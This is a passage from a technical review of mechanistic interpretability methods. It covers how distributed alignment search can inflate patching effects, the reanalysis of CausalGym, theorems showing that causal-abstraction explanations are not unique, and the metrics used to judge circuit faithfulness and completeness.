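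The exceptions also fit the explanation. Cross-entropy failed to exceed T in 28 of the 1,124 cases, and 27 of those came from tasks in which the base input's answer was "ever". The models gave this word a median probability of about 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering that probability further can raise z a great deal, but it hardly changes the probability of the desired answer and so barely reduces the cross-entropy loss that training minimizes.

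For tasks with two possible answers in thirteen of the models, the angle predicted the largest possible effect before training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. The fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, compresses its final logits, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. The largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of its 71 tasks, but in none once Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the compression.

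Testing on new prompts, the usual safeguard against overfitting, did not remove the excess. On indirect object identification with two names and held-out sentence templates, DAS still exceeded T in all 13 models tested. The excess comes from the direction, which all the prompts share, so it persists on new prompts of the same kind. On grammatical constructions that differed from the training ones, the median effect fell to 0.45 times T. The effect of DAS relative to T grew by 16% to 29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in each of three model families.

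### Inside the network

In earlier layers, several tokens may carry information about the answer, so patching one of them usually produces only part of T. Patching can also produce more than T. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole states of two words in a film review gave about 122% of T. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore call the effect of a learned direction inside the network inflated if it is larger than the measured effect of patching the whole state at the same site.

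They mapped 78 of the tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. Each site was one word or phrase of the prompt at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could affect, and the median excess at those sites was 0.14 times T. A smaller set of maps for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

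Much of the excess depends on attention. The state at an earlier token affects how strongly later heads attend to it. Let a be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to that state. Patching the whole state changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along a learned direction d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ), by the same algebra as before. Even when a·Δ is 0, so that changing the input doesn't affect the head's attention, patching along a mixture of a and Δ can make the head attend to the token.

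To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their values in the base run. Freezing removed 58% of the total amount by which the effect of DAS exceeded that of whole-state patching, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching itself. In a film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete with "great" or "terrible", patching the whole state of the verb "cherished" at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T. DAS at the same site had an effect of 0.86T, which fell to 0.09T when attention was frozen.

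Training a patch to match T does not solve the problem inside the network, because the model spreads that effect over several sites and the patch changes only one. With a squared-error loss aimed at T, the learned part's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09T, hardly better than the 0.11T with cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead aimed the squared error at the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned part's effect came close to that target. CDAS has the same weakness as aiming at T, since it is trained to reproduce the output of the entire source run regardless of which site is patched.

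A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. When effects are summed over the sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, as expected from the geometry.

### CausalGym reconsidered

These results change how one should read comparisons between methods. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score of a patch is

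log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) ]

where y_b and y_s are the base and source answers, p is the probability in the ordinary base run, and p* is the probability after the patch. This equals the change in z. The benchmark takes a method's best region of the sentence at each layer and averages over the layers. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42 and the difference of means 2.91.

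Arora and colleagues suspected that much of DAS's lead came from its access to the model's outputs during training. They borrowed the control task from research on probes and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that "he" and "she" became "dog" and "give". After they subtracted the control score, DAS scored 2.48 in the largest model and the probe scored 3.79. DAS also had some effect in a model with random initial weights. A control task corrects for what a method can do on a task as a whole, but it provides no baseline for the effect at a particular site.

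Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the published scores for DAS were higher than those of whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while those for the other methods were higher in 112 of 1,740. They also found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs. This error affected 19 tasks, in which the two sentences could differ in length, and made the simpler methods look worse than they were. Correcting it in the five smallest models raised the difference-of-means score on those tasks from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. DAS, retrained with the corrected code, still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching, so the error did not cause DAS's higher scores.

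Some of the original findings survived. In one task, the model should continue "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught" with "any", but with "some" if the sentence begins with "The". Arora and colleagues had concluded from their map of Pythia-1b that the negation passes from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, then to the main verb. Whole-state patching gave the same path. But DAS also gave an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times T at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where patching the word's whole state gave at most 0.06. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of that effect. A researcher who saw only the DAS map could think that the later layers still depended heavily on the first word.

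A learned part may also score higher than the whole state because of noise. In a 2024 study of sentiment, Curt Tigges and others reported a direction that scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, at a set of sites where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the test and got 114.7%, with a 95% range of about 85% to 137%. This range includes 100%, so the direction may not have a larger effect than the whole state.

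### The route test and the reporting check

Whole-state patching can miss sites that matter only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a component that is active only when two earlier components, A and B, are both active. If neither is active in the base run, patching A alone has no effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measure G*, the whole-state effect of a site in its best context. They patch the site by itself, then together with each of the other regions of the sentence at the same layer, subtracting the effect of patching that region alone. They pick the arrangement that gives the site the largest effect on the training pairs, and measure G* on the test pairs. In the example, patching B first would reveal the effect of A.

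The sites where G* is clearly above zero form what they call the network's route. Their route test compares a learned effect e with G* at each site, and they recommend reporting the comparison in three steps:

1. Measure G* and its uncertainty. At the readout, G* is exactly T.
2. If G* is clearly positive, report e/G*. Attribute any amount clearly above 1 to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
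3. If G* is not clearly positive, do not take e as evidence that the network uses the site. If e is clearly above both zero and G*, call the site off-route.

They also recommend measuring e again with attention frozen. The whole check needs at most five patched runs for each test pair. For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives these results, in multiples of T.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole state in its best context | Learned effect with attention frozen |
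|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned direction has a smaller effect than the whole state at "sweet" and a much larger effect at "cherished". The word "I" is off-route. Across the six small models, 4,300 sites were off-route for DAS, and their effects were usually small (a median of 0.04 times T).

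Interchange intervention accuracy can hide these differences. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites, but it was significantly more accurate at only 8,800 of them. At 322 of the others, both methods were right every time, so accuracy could not show that DAS had the larger effect.

The check compares only effect sizes, so researchers need other evidence to say which variable a direction carries. It would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues had good independent reasons to accept. The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a site. In the three-neuron network, the disputed direction would pass if the site were the whole hidden layer, but would be flagged as off-route if the site were only the first two neurons, because patching those two together has no effect.

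### Opposing signals

Whole-state patching might also be the wrong reference. Suppose a site holds two genuine signals that both change with the input, and one raises z while the other lowers it. With Δ = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1), the first coordinate has an effect of 1, the second has an effect of −1, and the whole state has an effect of 0. DAS could be right to find the first signal, which whole-state patching would hide. As with Wu and colleagues' cancelling subspaces, this example is the dormant case in rotated coordinates, apart from scale, so the additive decomposition cannot distinguish two genuine signals that cancel from the dormant case.

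Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output. At off-route sites the uncertainty range for G* had a median upper limit of 0.001 times T, so the network passes on almost nothing of what DAS finds there. This is a good argument against the claim that the site contributes to the answer on these inputs, but two real signals that cancelled each other would give the same result.

They also ran a more direct test. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two inputs may differ in both the noun and its number, as with "senators" and "minister", and the change of noun might partly offset the change of number. They built new pairs that differ only in number, such as "senators" and "senator". At the readout, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of task and model, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00. The control rules out the noun as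 the source of the excess, but not the possibility that a single feature, such as number, drives two opposing signals.

In tasks with two answers, an effect larger than T at the readout is a product of the patch, and opposing signals are not a plausible explanation. Any opposing contributions from earlier components have already been added together by then. At the readout, z depends almost entirely on the state's position along one direction, and patching along that direction alone gives T. Patching along another direction can exceed T only by moving the state further along the readout direction than the real change of input does.

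Parts of the network do oppose each other, sometimes strongly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small with their outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The part had a larger effect than the whole even though the intervention involved no training. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem, which they call unsolved, in which a partial circuit seems to recover more than the model's full performance because it leaves out heads that work against the correct answer.

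The additive decomposition does not explain the result for the 144 heads. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads were not lowering it while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was gone, replacing them raised the logit difference by 1.08. Their effect therefore depended on the state of the circuit, and a first-order theory leaves out that dependence.

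Such interactions also mean that whole-state patching can give different reference values depending on the direction of the patch. For one Name Mover head, copying its output from a normal prompt into a prompt with three unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58, while the reverse patch lowered it by only 0.29. This matters less for closely matched inputs, like those in most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used agreement prompts that differed in one word, the two directions ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The best-context measure accounts for some of the remaining dependence, but it adds only one other region from the same layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that it misses effects that need three regions at once or that pass through the earlier tokens of a phrase.

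Changing the objective does not settle which direction is more faithful either. Suppose a site held one signal with an effect of 1.5 times T and an opposing signal with an effect of −0.5 times T. Cross-entropy might isolate the first signal, while a squared error aimed at the net effect would have to mix in some of the second, so its direction would have the right size of effect despite capturing the wrong content. The experiments with different objectives therefore show that a larger effect is not, by itself, better evidence, but they don't show that the direction with the smaller effect is more faithful. For the off-route sites, Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether any ordinary input can make the network use the same routes as a patch does.

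## How much freedom the mapping from network to algorithm may have

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports an algorithm only if wrong algorithms would have scored lower. Researchers usually test a few candidates, so they rarely know how many others would have scored as high. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try a large share of the possible explanations.

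### Counting the explanations

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways, following the two orders in which researchers usually work.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues began by locating the sub-networks that could compute XOR alone. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each one, they then looked for logic gates that its neurons might be computing, and often more than one gate fitted a neuron. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs p and q takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "p or q" if a researcher treats both 1 and 2 as "true", and "p and q" if only 2 counts as "true". They kept every reading of a neuron that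 was consistent with the readings of the other neurons. The 85 sub-networks had an average of 535.8 interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and tried to match each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in the full network. They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

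As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment in the second search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the first. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates.

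Some of these conflicts are mild. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they name the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it, and a network that keeps two copies of a variable would produce such a pair. A sub-network that can compute XOR on its own may also have little to do with how the full network computes it. But the 159 assignments passed the test that researchers apply to the results of distributed alignment search (DAS), and they used only groups of neurons, without any rotation, so even a tightly restricted map can allow many explanations.

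Méloux and colleagues doubt that every researcher needs a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network can accept several, and they think the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups disappears once each side states its goal. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but predict the same results. The comparison is a little generous, because those two formulations agree about every experiment, whereas each explanation of the XOR network predicts only what happens when someone changes the neurons it mentions.

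### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, placed almost no limits on the alignment map φ. This map re-expresses a network's state in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables. In DAS, φ is a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any bijection. A bijection matches states to their new coordinates one to one, so the researcher can always translate back to a network state after a patch.

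Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ may be any bijection, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same state.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network clearly prefer it.
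4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly weak assumptions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail for language models because some can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

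The proof turns φ into a lookup table, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, p and q, its state is the pair (p, q), and it answers "true" if p + q exceeds 1.5. It therefore computes "p and q". Another algorithm gives the same answers but first computes a variable V, which is true if p and q are equal, and then answers "true" if V is true and p is 1. The network never compares p with q, so this algorithm looks like the wrong explanation of it.

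We can build the alignment by numbering the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 0 to 3 and letting φ send the state of input n to the coordinates (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. The first coordinate stands for V, with 0 and 3 meaning "true" and 1 and 2 meaning "false".

Next, we patch V from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0). The source has coordinates (0, 0) and the base has (2, 2), so copying the first coordinate gives (0, 2). In the algorithm, V is now true and p is still 1, so the answer should be "true". No ordinary input has the coordinates (0, 2), so φ has not yet assigned them a state. We can choose any unused state that makes the network answer "true", such as (5, 5). We can treat the other eleven mixed pairs of coordinates the same way. The result is a perfect IIA for an algorithm that the network does not follow in any ordinary sense. Whoever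 builds φ works out the right answer from the algorithm and then picks a state that produces it.

The full proof does this layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. There are always enough states, because any state that clearly favours an answer lies in a region of states that also favour it, and that region contains more points than any numbered list can hold. The fifth assumption matters only for runs without a patch, where φ cannot be used to choose the state.

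Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem establishes that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent could find one from a limited number of examples.

### Aligning algorithms with random networks

To see what gradient descent would find, Sutter and colleagues repeated DAS with a reversible residual network (RevNet) in place of the rotation. A RevNet is a neural network that can be run exactly backwards, so it is always a bijection. Adding layers or widening them gives it more freedom.

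The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task, (a = b) = (c = d), and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, as in the original DAS study, but was close to perfect in every layer with a ten-layer RevNet. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores these variables therefore depended on the kind of map. In a network with random weights, where no such variables should exist, the most complex RevNet still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

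The extra freedom also made it harder to choose between algorithms. In another task, a network had to compute

(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)

One algorithm follows the formula as written. Another checks whether a = b or e = f, and then whether c = d. With rotations as the mapping, the second algorithm fitted the trained network better, and the first did little better than chance in the later layers. With RevNets, both fitted almost perfectly.

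The largest experiments used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The algorithm had a single variable, the order of the names ("A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A"). Sutter and colleagues patched half of the dimensions of the middle layer and checked which of the two names the model preferred. With RevNets, they reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two larger models learn the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smaller ones, though less accurately after training than before.

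For the model with 410 million parameters, they also tracked the alignment through training. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before the first step, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. Simpler maps worked well only later in training. RevNets with one or two layers eventually reached perfect IIA, while rotations improved roughly in step with the model and came close only at the end.

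This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it suggests that the model gradually arranges the information in a form that a simple map can read and change. But Sutter and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the information is linear. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. The pattern also failed in one of five repetitions with different random seeds, where the model learned the task but the RevNet did not align with it, perhaps because of poor training settings.

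Gradient descent did not always find the alignment guaranteed by the theorem. For hierarchical equality, an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy in the trained network, even with a RevNet. The information was apparently still there, since no two inputs shared a state. But inputs for which the same equalities held had very similar states, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the RevNet was too small to separate them.

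### Why the learned maps worked on new inputs

The learned maps got their high scores on examples that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of training, for which a lookup table of the training examples would be useless. Sutter and colleagues do not settle why the maps worked on these new examples.

For hierarchical equality, the most likely reason is that the RevNet itself learned the task. Even a random network tends to give different inputs different states, so the RevNet can compute from the state whether a = b. It can store the result in the coordinates reserved for that variable and, when mapping back, produce a state for which the random network happens to give the right answer. With 1.28 million training patches, it had plenty of data to learn a general rule. The rule would work on new objects, but the map would have learned it, not the network, which is the same problem that powerful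 probes raise.

In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, even with a complex map. In the trained model, IIA was still perfect for the RevNet and fairly high for the rotation.

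A plausible explanation for this difference is that in a random model, the map has to learn separately for each name which states produce it. A trained model can already copy names from the prompt, so if the map changes the order signal, the model can do the copying, whatever the names are. The body of the paper mentions only that the map failed on new names, and the contrast between the random and the trained model appears in an appendix. The contrast is important because it means a successful alignment can be informative even with a very flexible map, if the test is hard enough. However, it comes from one model and one layer.

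### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers have long argued about whether computation is trivial in this way. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 pointed out that, on a naive account, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Suppose a rock warms in the sun and passes through the states s₁, s₂ and s₃, while a program passes through A, B and A. If s₁ and s₃ stand for A and s₂ stands for B, then on this account the rock has run the program.

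One reply is that a real implementation must also match what the program would have done with different input. The rock matches one run of the program, but that does not show it would have matched a run on other input. David Chalmers added that a computation's state usually has several parts. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another as the program requires. An arbitrary list of a rock's states does not have this structure.

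Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument, because causal abstraction already includes both replies to that argument. Causal abstraction gives each variable its own coordinates and requires the network to respond correctly to interventions. Even with these requirements, a network implements every algorithm for its task if the mapping φ is unrestricted.

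They mostly accept this conclusion. They hold that a system implements an algorithm relative to some class of permitted maps, and they are willing to let that class include every bijection. With such a map, an experimenter still knows how to set one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone, and what will happen as a result. They argue that, on a strictly interventionist view of explanation, it is hard to ask for more. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network.

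The mapping φ has limited value as a recipe for controlling the network. In the example with p and q, we could fill in φ only because we already knew which answer each patch should give and which states would produce it. Controlling the network through φ would teach us nothing about the network that we did not already know when we constructed φ.

### Implementation and good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard think some true claims of implementation explain little. They discuss a circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether a = b, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the output.

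We can also describe the circuit with two new variables. B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is true when D₁ and D₂ agree. On ordinary inputs, B₂ is true exactly when c = d. In these terms, the circuit seems to compare each pair and then compare the results, which is the usual algorithm for the task. This description also gives the right answers under intervention, but the interventions are strange. To make B₁ false, an experimenter has to hold D₁ at "false" while rewiring D₂ to compute whether c and d differ.

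Many people would deny that this circuit uses the usual algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that it implements the algorithm but that citing the algorithm may be a poor explanation of what the circuit does. This is in some tension with their view that a state represents something only if the system uses the information in it. Changing D₁ alone does not affect the output, so D₁ carries information about the first pair that the circuit does not use. They answer that the vehicle of the representation is the whole operation, including the change to D₂. Someone who wants to know what the circuit does when no experimenter intervenes can reasonably find this answer unsatisfying.

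In their view, a good explanation adds the ability to generalise. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and they want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has learned to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results, they should also manage with arrows instead of faces. This prediction depends on the new objects being encoded in the same internal variables as the old ones. An alignment that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

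There is some evidence that alignments can support such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira instead.

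No finite set of tests can guarantee this kind of generalisation. A comment on the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a short proof. If an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model on inputs 1 to n, one can always define a second model that gives the same outputs on those inputs but departs from the algorithm on input n + 1. Any confidence about the next input therefore requires further assumptions about the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly conclude that researchers also need to know how a system learns.

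### Linear maps

The usual way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This worked in the Pythia experiments, where rotations aligned well with the fully trained model and badly with the random one. But linearity is not a complete safeguard. DAS with a rotation has beaten chance in very wide random networks, and the disputed direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP was already linear.

Linear maps can also miss variables that a network uses. For example, in 2024 Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. They found what they called onion representations, in which each symbol has its own direction and its position in the sequence determines the size of the vector. Suppose the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence X, Y, X then has a value of 1.01 along the direction for X and 0.1 along the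 direction for Y. The first and third symbols share a direction, so patching along it changes both. No linear subspace holds the third symbol alone, but a non-linear map can separate the two sizes, which makes it possible to change only one. A researcher who allowed only rotations could wrongly conclude that the network does not store the third symbol as a separate variable.

Other examples are less of a problem. The circle of weekdays is curved but lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. Patching only one of the two dimensions can move the state off the circle, but patching both dimensions copies a whole point from the source's circle, so a rotation with two reserved dimensions works. Researchers once cited the Othello-playing model as a non-linear case, but this is doubtful because later work found a linear description of the board. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable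 in a pretrained large language model with a truly non-linear representation.

This may be partly because of the methods researchers use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, points out that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and DAS with rotations all produce linear features, whose values come from projecting a state onto a line. Researchers who rely on these tools would have trouble noticing features that aren't linear.

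By the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues, whether a map keeps an algorithm's variables separate depends on whether it mixes the variables' blocks. Linearity also has little to do with this. Their example has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, in separate blocks. The new coordinates are y₂ = x₂ and y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ requires both coordinates. A rotation, which is linear, can mix blocks in the same way. The theorem only compares one map with another, so it can't be used to choose the initial blocks.

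### Penalties for complexity

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. An onion representation could then pass if a fairly simple non-linear map could separate the positions, while the enormous lookup table in the proof would fail. The Pythia results give this idea some support, because the trained model needed a much simpler map than the random one.

The difficulty is deciding how to measure a map's complexity and how much to accept. A map that takes one layer in a RevNet might need many terms as a polynomial, and vice versa. Even with an agreed measure, researchers would still have no rule for deciding whether an IIA of 95% from a two-layer map is better evidence than 85% from a rotation. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who work with probes had the same argument about accuracy and complexity and never settled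 it.

A more modest use of map complexity is to compare networks rather than to set a limit. If a trained network and a random network with the same architecture need equally complex maps, the alignment is poor evidence that training produced the algorithm. If the trained network needs a much simpler map, training has at least made the relevant information easier to extract, though the network may still not use it in the way the algorithm describes.

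### Harder tests of generalisation

Testing on new inputs requires no assumption about the shape of a representation, so it applies equally to onion-shaped, circular and linear ones. How much it shows depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In the hierarchical equality task, every test input consisted of new random vectors, and a random network still scored more than 80%. But testing on new names did distinguish the trained Pythia model from the random one.

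Requiring a map to generalise mainly rules out maps that have memorised their training data, and a map that generalises can still reach the output by an unusual route. The disputed direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP met two of the proposed constraints, linearity and generalisation, but was still a bad guide to the model's ordinary computation.

### Evidence about how networks encode information

A researcher could also choose the map to fit what is already known about a representation. For weekdays, the map would use a circle, and for the recurrent networks studied by Csordás and others, it would separate vectors by magnitude. This approach handles non-linear cases best because it adds only as much freedom as the evidence justifies.

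A study of steering by Daniel Wurgaft and others shows how the choice can affect the results. According to a summary in Kavli IPMU's *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026), moving a state in a straight line made the model's output jump between concepts that are not neighbours. Moving it along the curve where the natural states lie shifted the output gradually from one value to the next, much as it changes without intervention.

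Using evidence about encoding to justify a linear map is circular if that evidence comes from a method that assumes linear features. Sutter and colleagues raise this problem and suggest comparing several kinds of map on the same network, but they admit that they cannot yet use such a comparison to argue for one hypothesis. In a 2026 position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues draw on the theory of causal inference to specify what makes a mapping from activations to high-level structure valid.

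Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the non-uniqueness results by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to say what it is. Their method takes each network's circuit for a task and makes variants of the network by altering components outside that circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether the internal states of one network resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

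They tested this on 600 small transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to the counting algorithms. On indirect object identification, similarity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

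Because the algorithms are known, this check is better than those in most alignment studies. But the method requires knowing in advance which components belong to the circuit, and it measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one network's states into the other's. It might therefore classify two networks as different even though they follow the same algorithm, for example if one used an onion representation to store a sequence and the other gave each position its own subspace.

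## Tests proposed for settling disputes between explanations

Makelov's and Wu's groups got nearly the same measurements in GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP but drew different conclusions, partly because they were testing different claims. There are at least five kinds of claims about a subspace, and evidence for one kind may not be much evidence for another.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
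|---|---|---|
| The site carries information about a variable | A decoder recovers the variable on new inputs and beats a suitable control | The states have the same distribution for every value of the variable |
| Changing the subspace can steer the output | Patching it changes the output as predicted on new inputs | Patches of the claimed size leave the output as it was |
| The network uses the subspace on ordinary inputs | The variable's ordinary effect passes through it, and independent tests find what writes and reads it | Changing the variable in the input never changes what the subspace contributes |
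| The subspace is the only route | Holding it at its base value while the variable changes leaves the output unchanged | The output still changes |
| The network implements a given algorithm | Patches have the predicted effects for every variable, including where rival algorithms predict something else | Patches reliably contradict the algorithm under every permitted alignment map |

The first two claims are independent because a direction can carry information while disconnected from the output, and a dormant direction can steer the output when a researcher activates it. A network uses a direction on ordinary inputs only if both claims are true. A researcher can hold a direction fixed to test whether it is the only route, but the result can mislead if a backup component responds. A network can also implement an algorithm without a single route for each variable, for example by keeping two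 copies of a variable.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a set of components, sometimes with the connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the circuit they found in GPT-2 Small. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the average when everything outside circuit C has been knocked out. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if the two also stay close after the researcher removes any subset K of the circuit from both:

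|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every K

A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is a set K of other components in the circuit such that removing both v and K gives a substantially different score from removing K alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with an example why faithfulness is not enough. A model copies its binary input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Node A alone is a faithful circuit, and so is node B alone. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and play the same role in the model. Removing A from the full model leaves the output equal to X, but removing it from the circuit that contains only A leaves nothing, so that circuit is incomplete. The circuit with both nodes is complete, and it is also minimal by the definition above, since B matters once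 A is removed.

Interventions on single nodes also distinguish between the candidate explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters would predict 0.

Completeness is difficult to check in a real model. The indirect object circuit has 26 heads, which give about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample subsets and search for bad cases, and they found some. Their circuit still did much better on completeness than a simpler circuit that was also faithful.

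Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test, but two other circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

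### What the ablation does to the score

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to change components, single connections or whole paths;
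- which replacement values to use;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage an ordinary run or repair an altered one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything else.

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The value used to replace components outside a circuit can alone determine how well the circuit scores. Suppose a network outputs a × c, where a varies with the input and c is always 5, and a researcher proposes a circuit containing only the component that computes a. If c is replaced with its mean, every output stays correct and the circuit looks perfect. If c is replaced with zero, every output becomes 0 and the circuit looks useless. Both scores are correct because the first test requires the circuit to supply only what varies between inputs, while the second requires it to supply the constant too.

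Wang and colleagues took their replacement averages from prompts with three unrelated names. In every ordinary prompt for the task, one name appears twice, so an average over those prompts would have kept the information that some name was repeated, and the circuit would not have had to compute it. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserved the grammar.

The result of a test can also depend on whether it replaces components or connections. If a researcher replaces only the outputs of heads outside the circuit, the heads inside it can still pass information through connections the explanation omits. Replacing the omitted connections prevents this. Wang and colleagues specified the indirect object circuit in terms of connections but evaluated it by replacing the outputs of heads.

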